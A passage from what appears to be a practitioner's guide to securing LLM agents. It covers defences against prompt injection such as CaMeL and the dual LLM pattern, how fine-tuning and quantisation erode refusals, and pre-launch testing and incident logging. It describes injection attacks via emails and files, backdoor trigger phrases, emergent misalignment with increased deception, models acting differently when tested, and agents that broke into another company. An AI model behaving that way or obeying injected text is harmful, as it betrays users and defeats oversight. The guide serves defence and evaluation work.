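Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to data and software. Its controls let users allow access for one task or only once. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the security of these controls depends on how carefully each company implements them, so a tool's support for the protocol does not show that its permissions are secure.

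### Limits on spending and speed

A spending limit should cover everything an agent can spend money on, including computing and paid services, and should apply to all copies of the agent together. If ten copies of a purchasing agent each have a limit of $500 a day, the company can lose $5,000 a day.

Limits on speed give staff time to notice a problem. Suppose each employee's assistant can look up 50 customer records an hour. An attacker who controls one assistant would need 8,000 hours, or about 11 months, to copy 400,000 records. With 100 assistants, the attacker would need only 80 hours, so the company should also limit total lookups across all assistants. The right limit depends on normal use, and one set too low will interrupt staff on busy days.

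### Memory and logs

Because outsiders can influence what an agent remembers, software should record who wrote the text behind each stored item and when. It should also keep each customer's memory separate and delete items after a set period. Staff need a way to restore an earlier version of the memory, because deleting a hostile email does not remove a false note that the agent made from it.

Logs need protection from the agent too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise running agents without write access to logs. A separate service should record each action as it passes through, instead of relying on the agent to report what it did. The service should not store passwords or more customer data than investigators need, because that would make the log worth stealing.

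### Six design patterns

These limits work better if the system also separates outside text from decisions about what to do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to do this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so every pattern makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

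In the **action-selector** pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. For example, a shop's chatbot might only be able to send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password page.

**Plan-then-execute** lets the agent see the results of its tool calls, but only after it has fixed the list of calls. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then send one email. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but they can change what the email says.

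**Map-reduce** gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a strictly limited answer. For example, a system might need to email a month's invoices to the accounts department. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, and the system then sends the files that are identified as invoices. Malicious instructions in a file can at most cause that file to be treated as an invoice.

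The **dual LLM** pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model that has tools but never sees outside text, and a quarantined model that reads that text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a name such as "address 1". The privileged model can then request a message to "address 1" without seeing what the quarantined model wrote.

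**Code-then-execute** extends this idea. The privileged model writes a complete program, including any calls to quarantined models, before the system reads outside data.

**Context minimisation** removes text the model no longer needs. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the model into a large discount. The model first turns the request into a search for current offers. Software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer.

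| Pattern | What it prevents | What can still happen | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Outside data influencing the model | The model picks the wrong action from the list | Requests that nobody planned for fail |
| Plan-then-execute | Outside data adding steps | False content in a planned message, or misuse of a broad tool | The agent can't choose its next step from what it finds |
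| Map-reduce | One document affecting how the system treats another | A document gets the wrong label | Works only for tasks that divide into separate items |
| Dual LLM | Outside text reaching the model that has tools | The quarantined model returns a false value | The planner can't react to what the text means |
| Code-then-execute | Outside data adding steps to the program | False values pass through the program | The planner must foresee the cases that may arise |
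| Context minimisation | The user's wording influencing the final answer | The wording influences the first step | The answer may miss details of the request |

The patterns protect less when a single tool can do many things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that is only allowed to find and move files. An attacker could still get it to move sensitive files to a public drive using only permitted commands. A deployer should therefore give the agent narrow tools, such as one that moves tax documents into a particular folder.

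### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the best-known system of the code-then-execute kind. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced it in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

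1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, asks a quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out a program step by step, starts to run it. The program is in a restricted version of Python, so the interpreter can keep track of every value.
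3. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it with its source and with who may read it. The email came from outside, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
4. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. This is a short piece of code that examines the recipient, the message and their labels, then allows or denies the action. If the recipient is not a known, trusted address, the system can ask the user.

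The fixed program stops the email from adding an action, such as forwarding the whole inbox. The labels guard against an email that supplies a false address for Bob. A system using only the dual LLM pattern would send the reminder to that address, and Willison acknowledges this weakness in the original design.

A CaMeL program can contain choices, such as sending a reminder only if an invoice is overdue. Outside data can affect which choice the program makes but can't add a new one. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quarantined model detecting an attack, so it holds even when an attack on that model fully succeeds.

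### How much work CaMeL can still do

Debenedetti and colleagues first reported that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. In a revised version of their paper, it completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. Other researchers have since measured much larger losses than these seven percentage points, which would be a modest sacrifice for such strong protection.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with CaMeL's policies on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared an adapted version of CaMeL with another defence on all 97 AgentDojo tasks.

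| Test | Comparison | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, revised | 84% with no protection | 77% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% for CaMeL with policies off | 37.5% with policies on |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% for CaMeL with policies off | 37.5% with policies on |
| *SecureClaw* | 60.8% for the SecureClaw defence | 29.9% |

The banking results come from few tasks and have wide margins of error, but the drop is large for both models. Many banking tasks require the agent to use outside information in a payment, which a strict policy forbids.

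The fixed program provides much of the protection before any policy runs. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that the program for that task would never contain. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 240 completed runs with GPT-5.2 and 4 of 382 with MiMo-v2.5 when the policies were off, and in none when they were on. A company drafting internal summaries might reasonably leave the policies off and accept the higher rate for a more useful system, but a bank probably shouldn't, particularly since these attacks were not adapted to CaMeL.

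A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent did very little. In *MetaPermit* (2026), CaMeL had 5,581 runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed, and in 4,706 of them the agent made at most two tool calls. Buyers should therefore ask for the task completion rate alongside the attack success rate.

Some of the poor results may come from how researchers connected CaMeL to the benchmark. Its planner has to write the whole program before seeing any data, so it needs a description of what each tool will return. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this out, and they had to add it to get reasonable results. A company that tries CaMeL will need to describe what its own tools return.

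### Improvements since 2025

Microsoft's FIDES is one attempt to recover the lost usefulness. It plans one step at a time instead of writing a whole program first, so it can react to what it finds. It also labels data and hides untrusted text from the planner when reading the text would restrict later actions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that, with suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With the policies enforced, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's o1 model.

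Garby and colleagues built RANDORI, an agent that tests its program in a simulated environment before touching real data. Its planner can also approve some uses of outside information in advance. RANDORI completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, and across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both attacks, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent can't use labels to distinguish a real bill from a forged one, so the only choices are to block all such payments or have someone check the bill.

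CaMeL checks its policies as the program runs, so it may do an hour of work before reaching a forbidden step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by checking the whole program before it runs. If company policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT rejects a program without an approval step and prompts the planner to add one. It simplifies loops to make this check possible, so it may reject some safe programs.

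*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to a harder setting, agents that operate a graphical screen. The planner has to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and unexpected pages without seeing any of them, so its programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Attackers could still mislead the model that reads the screen and steer the agent down a harmful path that the plan already included, such as one leading to a malicious website.

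### Remaining weaknesses

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent and can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that text one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next agent as part of its instructions. In their demonstration, job applicants' details went to an outside address even though every agent ran CaMeL. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the data's labels.

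Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for the strongest two. Better planners may therefore reduce the drop in task completion from this kind of protection. But the researchers ran these tests without data policies, so a company that needs them should expect a larger drop.

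The labels can be wrong. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter lost track of private or untrusted information. They wrote computer-checked proofs for their own interpreter, but these still assume that whoever builds the tools labels the data correctly and checks it before each sensitive action.

CaMeL also trusts the user's first message. Tallam and Miller recommend screening that message too, because criminals can trick an employee into pasting a harmful request. They also warn that the second, quarantined model adds delay, possibly more than ten seconds when an assistant reads ten emails. *ToolFence* (2026) likewise found CaMeL much slower than lightweight filters. A smaller quarantined model would reduce the delay, and a company could run it on its own computers so that the planner's provider never sees the emails.

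The policies may be the greatest burden, because someone has to write one for each tool and update it when the business changes. Willison also worries about designs that require ordinary users to think about security policies. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels of checking. Reading public data needs only a basic check, changes to a user's own files need confirmation, and irreversible actions get the full set of checks. This is sensible, though they offer little test evidence for it.

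### What probabilistic controls add

Permission checks don't detect dishonesty in allowed messages, so an agent that may email a customer can send a fraudulent reply as well as an honest one. Classifiers can catch some fraudulent replies, and marking outside text as data makes the model less likely to write them. David C notes that even putting such text between simple tags can help. These measures take little effort, and they also reduce how often an attack gets far enough to test the firmer limits on what the agent can reach and do.

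Filters that detect hostile text come second because adaptive attacks can get past them. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates such attacks by rewriting prompt injections to get past whatever defence it faces. CaMeL and a similar system, ROPE, resisted it best because they restrict where the information in a tool call may come from instead of looking for hostile text.

Deterministic controls can also be badly designed. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified, CaMeL-style check on agents that run typed commands on a computer, and found no measurable gain in security. Of the defences added in that comparison, only a model trained to resist injections did measurably better. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. Still, a rule that permits a very powerful command may also permit the attack, and in such cases a better model may help more than another rule.

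### Rebuilding the support agent

The retailer has already decided that customers must sign in and that refunds have limits. It must now build a system that enforces those decisions. Most requests are predictable, so it doesn't need a planner that writes a new program each time. A fixed process based on the simpler patterns is cheaper to build and easier to check.

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The login system issues a credential that works for 15 minutes and only for that customer's orders. A reading model with no tools turns the message into an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the customer and applies the refund rules. A writing model then drafts the reply from the product name, the decision and the returns policy, without seeing the customer's message or the delivery instructions.

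| Change | Attack it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A credential for one signed-in customer | A message makes the agent read other customers' orders | A thief with a stolen password sees one customer's orders |
| A reading model without tools | Hidden text triggers an action outside the list | The model chooses the wrong order or reason |
| Refund rules in ordinary software | Someone persuades the model to exceed the limit | A customer lies about damage and gets up to $100 per order |
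| A writing model that never sees the customer's text | Text in the message or delivery instructions controls the reply | The model makes an ordinary mistake |
| Outgoing traffic only to the order, refund and email systems | The agent sends data to an attacker's server | A reply discloses something to the signed-in customer |
| An allow list of tool versions | An update quietly adds a new power | An approved version has an undiscovered flaw |

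An attacker now needs at least 20 orders, each on a customer account the attacker controls, to reach the daily refund limit of $2,000. That is much harder than sending one clever email. But a customer who lies about a broken lamp needs no prompt injection, and the retailer has to deal with such lies as it would if a person were answering.

The new design is less helpful in some ways. Replies will sound less personal, because the writing model isn't given details such as the lamp being a birthday present. A complaint that involves three orders and a missing parcel won't fit the list, so a member of staff will have to handle it. If the list covers 80% of 1,000 messages a day, staff will still handle 200.

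Questions such as whether a sofa will fit through a door should go to a separate agent that can read the product catalogue but not customers' orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who use a furniture retailer as their example, point out that customers may still get this agent to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot. A classifier that rejects questions about other subjects helps, but it can miss a message that combines a furniture question with an unrelated one. The worst result is bad publicity, so a probabilistic control such as this classifier is adequate.

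If the warehouse later gets its own agent, the support system should send it an order number and an action from a fixed list, never the customer's words. Otherwise, the text that the reading model was meant to isolate could reach the warehouse agent as an instruction.

### Common failures

Permissions tend to grow because each addition solves somebody's problem. For instance, a team gives an agent wider access during a busy week, and nobody removes it afterwards. Every extra permission should have an owner and an end date, so that it expires unless someone renews it. Staff can also remove permissions that the agent hasn't used for 90 days, after checking that they aren't needed for annual jobs such as tax returns.

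Approvals also become outdated when an update changes what a tool can do. An approval should therefore name the tool's version, the permitted actions and the data, and a change to any of these should cancel it. The same applies to an approval given by clicking "always allow", which should also expire after a day or at the end of the task.

Employees often connect unvetted tools as experiments. Someone tries a free calendar tool to see whether it is useful, and colleagues start to depend on it before anyone checks who made it. A ban alone may encourage people to hide such tools. The company will do better if it also offers a sandbox with invented data where staff can try a tool the same day, and promises to decide within a week whether they can use it with the real system.

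## Testing before launch and after every change

The retailer's rebuilt support agent has sensible limits, but a programmer may have made a mistake in the refund rules or left an old full-access account active. To find such mistakes, the retailer has to test the whole system, including the models, the software around them, their permissions and the staff who take over difficult cases. The results go out of date whenever somebody changes any part of it.

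### Turning the threat model into tests

Every harm in the threat model should have at least one test. Testers need a copy of the system with the same permissions as the live one, but with dummy accounts and invented customers. The table shows some of the retailer's tests.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A signed-in customer tries to see someone else's orders | The order system returns another customer's record | No failures |
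| Testers ask for refunds above $100, second refunds on one order, and more than $2,000 in a day | The refund system pays | No failures |
| Testers put hostile text in emails and delivery instructions | The text influences the reply or triggers an action outside the list | No failures in three days of attempts |
| Customers report damaged or missing goods | The agent picks the wrong order or reason | At most 15 failures in 765 messages |
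| Customers send complaints that fit no option on the list | The agent acts instead of passing the case to staff | At most 5 failures in 200 messages |
| Customers write angry or oddly worded but harmless messages | The agent refuses to help | At most 10 failures in 200 messages |

The first two tests check deterministic controls, which should give the same answer every time. A few trials of each rule, including amounts just below and just above its limit, are therefore enough until someone changes the software. The later tests depend on a model whose answers vary, so they need many trials.

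Testers should compare the order and refund records before and after each test, because an agent can complete a task and still do damage along the way. They should also test the model with harmless requests that sound alarming, because a model could otherwise look safe by refusing everything. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for measuring and repairing safety loss, therefore scores refusals of these requests separately from refusals of harmful ones.

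Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for scenarios based on the company's own system. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a small Llama model before and after training on school maths problems. After training, the model was much less harmful on one benchmark and more harmful on another, so a company that had run only one of them would have confidently concluded that training made the model safer or less safe, depending on which benchmark it used.

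### Letting testers adapt

A fixed list of known attacks is a useful quick check, but adaptive attackers have beaten most of the defences that passed such lists. The retailer therefore needs testers who adapt their attacks to the system's responses. They should know how the defences work and have a concrete goal, such as getting another customer's address or a refund that isn't owed.

The testers should record how many attempts they made and how long they spent, so that the retailer can work out the rate of successful attacks. The retailer should add each successful attack to its fixed list. After fixing each weakness, it should ask the testers to find another way in, because a fix may block only the wording they used.

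A small company may have the budget for only a few days of this testing. It should spend them on the control whose failure would do the most damage.

### Setting the pass mark first

Before testing starts, the team should write down the scenarios, the number of trials, the definition of a failure and the pass mark, and name the person who can stop the launch. If the pass mark isn't set in advance, a team with a launch date can easily find reasons why an agent's 12 mistakes are acceptable.

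A company that adjusts its system prompt until the agent passes 200 test messages should keep other messages for the final test. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used one set of 200 prompts to develop the experiment and another 400 for the final test, and registered the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data they applied to. On the first set, a compressed copy of the model Qwen3-4B seemed to comply with jailbreaks about 10 points more often than the original. On the second, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for running several tests.

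Companies often use a second model to grade the answers, but the grader can be wrong. In one of Kaya's tests, an automated grader rated 21.1% of replies harmful, while an estimate from Kaya's own labels was 38.3%. Much of the disagreement concerned replies that a length limit had cut off just as they began to comply. Staff should grade a sample by hand and decide in advance how to count such borderline cases.

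### Fine-tuning can undo safety training

Fine-tuning is the best-studied reason to test again. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models and gave them 330 harmful requests from 11 categories. Ten harmful training examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, caused a smaller but still serious loss of refusals.

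In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) studied a case between these two. They trained four open models on 54,928 examples that described cyberattacks without including working malicious code. A security company might use similar material to build an assistant for its analysts.

| Study | Model | Training data | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
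|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| ElZemity and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Descriptions of attacks | 9.1% | 68.7% |
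| ElZemity and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Descriptions of attacks | 8.6% | 63.2% |
| ElZemity and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Descriptions of attacks | 7.8% | 71.4% |
| ElZemity and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 8B | Descriptions of attacks | 9.5% | 72.0% |

The two studies measured different things. Qi and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if it received the worst of five harmfulness ratings. The Kent figures are average failure rates over five runs of a prompt-injection test. That test also included jailbreaks typed by the user, so 68.7% is not the rate at which a hostile web page would take over an agent.

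According to research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, safety training is easily disturbed by later training, partly because it seems to act mainly on the first few words of an answer and on a small part of the model's weights. The content of the new data also matters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found much less damage when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions instead of answers written by others.

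How much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety can also depend on its original safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a Llama 2 model on different sets of safety examples, then fine-tuned them all on the Alpaca dataset. Harmful answers rose from about 7% to 44.7% when the safety examples resembled Alpaca, and to 39.7% when they did not. With an added defence during fine-tuning, the rates were 27.7% and 17.3% respectively. Choosing dissimilar safety data therefore helps, but much of the safety is still lost. Most customers never see a developer's safety data, so they have to test the fine-tuned model.

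Better training data can reduce the loss of safety. When ElZemity and colleagues reworded every example to include warnings and legal limits, prompt-injection failure rates fell to between 4.2% and 6.3%, lower than before fine-tuning. Failures on misinformation stayed slightly above their original level in all four models. Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data, which cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 examples brought no further improvement, with a rate of 22.1%.

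Inspecting the training data is not enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that learned to misbehave from lists of numbers generated by a badly behaved model, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

All the models in the table are old or small by the standards of late 2026. A developer's own fine-tuning service may also prevent some of the damage. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful, and the service's log recorded a safety evaluation. But small open models still have the problem. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), harmless training on news summaries made a multilingual model better at summarising but raised its rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 4.5 points, according to an automated classifier. A company should therefore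 test every language in which it serves customers.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

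These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could have missed the change. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. A company that trains a coding assistant on its own old programs might include some flaws by accident, though probably not in every example, as the experiment did.

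Models seem to differ greatly in how susceptible they are to this problem. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets that can cause it, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two were the newest models in the study.

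It is too early to conclude that new models are immune. The researchers trained each model only once on each set of data, and their method may have altered less of Qwen3.8 because of that model's unusual design. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 for deception despite its low average. A short test can miss an increase in deception. After training on one set of flawed maths answers, the eight models gave no bad answers to the eight questions that most researchers use, although deception had increased by 0.31 on average.

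### Compressing the model

Companies that run a model on their own computers often compress it to save memory. 4-bit quantisation rounds each weight to one of 16 values, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its original size. The compressed model may still write well but refuse harmful requests less often.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 builds of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine builds, text quality stayed the same or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular quantization methods. Another common format, Q4_K_M, changed refusals by less than 3 percentage points in every model.

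Kaya's tests of three models, with 3 to 4 billion weights each, show that compression can also make a model refuse more. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests in the same style. Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful when compressed, in a different test. Neither file size nor a general quality score predicted these changes, so a company has to compare each compressed build with the original.

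Some systems compress the text given to a model rather than the model itself. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) suggests that the model can still understand a harmful request in compressed form without recognising it as something to refuse. An engineer who adds compression to save money may not think of it as a safety change.

### New prompts, tools and model versions

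A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour without any retraining. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 1.8% of harmful requests under one system prompt and 5.5% under another. The output format can also affect behaviour. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o gave more bad answers when asked to reply in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Testers should therefore use the live product's system prompt and output format.

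A new model version may be better overall but worse at the one thing a company depends on, as Claude Opus 5.5 was with pasted text. The team has to revise the threat model before testing a new tool.

### Why one run is not enough

A language model can give different answers to the same request because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Fraser and colleagues sent a fine-tuned model the same request for racist abuse twice. It criticised the user the first time and wrote the abuse the second.

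Random differences in training can also change how often a model complies with harmful requests. The team produced 150 versions of two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on 440 harmful requests. Two versions of the Llama model had the same training data and settings and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines, for example, the order of the training examples. One complied with 73% of the requests and the other with 82%, a difference of about 40 requests.

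A single test run can't show that one version is safer than another when their scores differ by only a few points. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating the runs and changing only one thing at a time. If a company replaces the model and rewrites the prompt on the same day, it won't know which change caused a rise in failures. Someone who fine-tunes a model should also test the exact copy that will be deployed, since another copy trained the same way may behave differently.

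Individual answers can change even when the overall rate of harmful replies does not. Kaya found that mild 8-bit compression had no clear effect on that rate but changed the grade on 3% to 10% of prompts. A single answer that passed before a change and fails after it is worth reading, but it doesn't prove that the new version is worse.

### How many trials to run

Suppose the retailer's current agent picks the wrong order or reason in 1% of cases, and the retailer wants to know whether a new version does so in 3%. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₂, each version needs approximately this many trials:

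n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning the test would wrongly find a difference between two equally good versions 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. With rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004, or about 765 trials per version.

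With only 100 trials of each version, there is a 22% chance that the worse one would have no more failures than the better one. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 trials per version, but large changes take far fewer to detect. If Mistral 7B's failure rate rises from 9.1% to 68.7%, 30 trials of each version should produce about 3 failures before the change and 21 after it. A company can therefore run a short test after every change to detect a large rise in failures, and run the long test only after changes that could plausibly cause a smaller rise.

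Checking one version against a fixed mark takes fewer trials than comparing two versions, because only one of the rates is uncertain. The retailer chose its mark of 15 failures in 765 trials on this basis. A version with a true failure rate of 1% would almost always pass, and one with a true failure rate of 3% would fail the check about 95% of the time.

The formula assumes independent trials, and failures cluster, so the retailer should use 765 different messages instead of repeating a few.

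Testing both versions of a model on the same prompts often makes a comparison more sensitive, because testers can concentrate on the prompts where the results differ. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B, the original alone complied with 54 of the 400 jailbreak prompts, and the compressed copy alone complied with 13. If compression had made no difference, those 67 prompts should have split roughly evenly.

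A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that two versions are equally safe, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. The retailer should decide in advance how large a rise it could accept, and approve the new version only if the results show that a larger rise is unlikely.

### What to repeat after a change

Running every test after every small correction would be slow, and staff would soon look for ways around the tests, so the retailer can match them to the change.

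| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All tests, in every language the product supports, with new adaptive attacks and questions unrelated to the training task |
| New model version or replacement model | All tests, with new adaptive attacks |
| Compressed model or compressed input | Ordinary tasks and refusals, compared with the uncompressed version on the same messages |
| New system prompt or output format | Ordinary tasks, refusals and the list of saved attacks |
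| New tool or permission | Tests of each new harm in the revised threat model, with new adaptive attacks on the combination of tools |
| Changed refund rules or other ordinary software | Every rule the change could affect |

An urgent security fix may not leave time for full testing. The retailer can run the short test the same day, require approval for more of the agent's actions, and finish the longer tests within a week.

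The amount of testing should also depend on how much harm a failure could do. If software limits every refund to $100, a small rise in the agent's error rate is acceptable, and 200 trials may be enough. A hospital whose agent sorts urgent referrals has a much stronger reason to run thousands.

### What testing cannot show

A test that finds no failures can't rule out a low failure rate or an attack that no tester tried. Test staff may also be more alert than the busy people who will handle real cases. A company can reduce the gap between testing and real use by first giving the new version to a small share of its customers.

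Some faults appear only under conditions that testers are unlikely to guess. Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave when a request contained a secret phrase. It failed 4.2% of ordinary tests, not much worse than the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the phrase was present. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier research in which some attempts to repair a model hid the bad behaviour until a particular context brought it back. A buyer who doesn't know who fine-tuned a model can't rule out such faults by testing, and should choose another supplier or restrict what the model can reach.

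Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so good test results do not guarantee the same behaviour in use.

### Signs of a test that is only for show

A company under pressure to launch can run many tests and learn very little. Managers and customers should be suspicious if:

- nobody can say what result would have stopped the launch;
- the test system has fewer tools or permissions than the live one;
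- the report gives a percentage without the number of trials or a description of the failures;
- testers use the same attacks every time and may not change them;
- the team repeats a failed test until it passes.

Repeating a failed test until it passes is especially harmful because it can look like diligence. If a faulty version has a 30% chance of passing a test, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three runs. The team should count all the runs together, or fix the fault and test again with new messages.

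Tests that have never delayed a release are also suspect, although a careful team may find its faults early. A manager can check by asking an engineer to plant a fault in the test copy, such as a refund limit of $1,000 instead of $100. If the agent still passes, the tests need repair before anyone relies on them.

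## Detecting and responding to incidents

No test can find every failure, so a deployer also has to notice failures in use and stop them before they do much damage. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) defines an incident as any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to unintended or harmful results, including accidents as well as attacks. OWASP also describes four levels of skill at detecting incidents. Organisations at the lowest level learn of incidents from users' complaints, when the damage may already be days old.

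### What to log

Investigators need to reconstruct what the model read, produced and did. The table combines questions from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre with log fields from the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) by CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time and session number | Which conversations does the incident involve, and in what order? |
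| Full input, including the system prompt and any documents the system retrieved | What text influenced the model? |
| Output, exactly as the model produced it | What did the customer see, and did private data leave? |
| Every tool call and its result, including failures | What did the agent change or try to change? |
| Model name, version and settings | Did something change shortly before the failure? |
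| Identity used, both the agent's and the person's | Whose permissions did the agent use? |
| Changes to tools and permissions | Did someone give the agent more power? |

CoSAI also lists confidence scores and measures of gradual change in the model's behaviour, but a deployer that rents a model often can't get these.

Full logs create a privacy risk because customers tell a support agent about illnesses, debts and divorces. CoSAI recommends putting privacy controls on logged prompts and deciding on storage periods when the system is designed. The online retailer might keep full conversations for 90 days and records of tool calls, which contain less personal information, for a year. Software can remove card numbers before storing the text and require a case number before anyone can read a conversation.

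Deleting logs too soon can also destroy evidence of an incident. In the Hugging Face case described below, almost eight weeks passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the discovery that its agents had broken into another company. A 30-day retention limit would have erased the record of those signs before then. Whatever period a deployer chooses, staff need a way to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

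### Early signs

Staff should watch for failed tool calls. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face failed. A customer who mistypes an order number causes one failed lookup, but an agent under an attacker's control might cause 200 in a minute. Other warning signs include refunds that reach the daily limit, requests to an unfamiliar address, and an agent that reads far more records than its task needs.

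Some attacks show up only in a sequence of actions, such as opening a salary file and then emailing a supplier. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in July it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that this was new and thought it should be standard.

A planted record gives a much clearer signal. The retailer can add an invented customer to its database and set an alert for any attempt to read that record. No real customer will ask about it, so an alert means a program is searching where it shouldn't or an employee has made a mistake. Each planted record reveals only searches that touch it, so the retailer might plant 20.

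### The false-alarm problem

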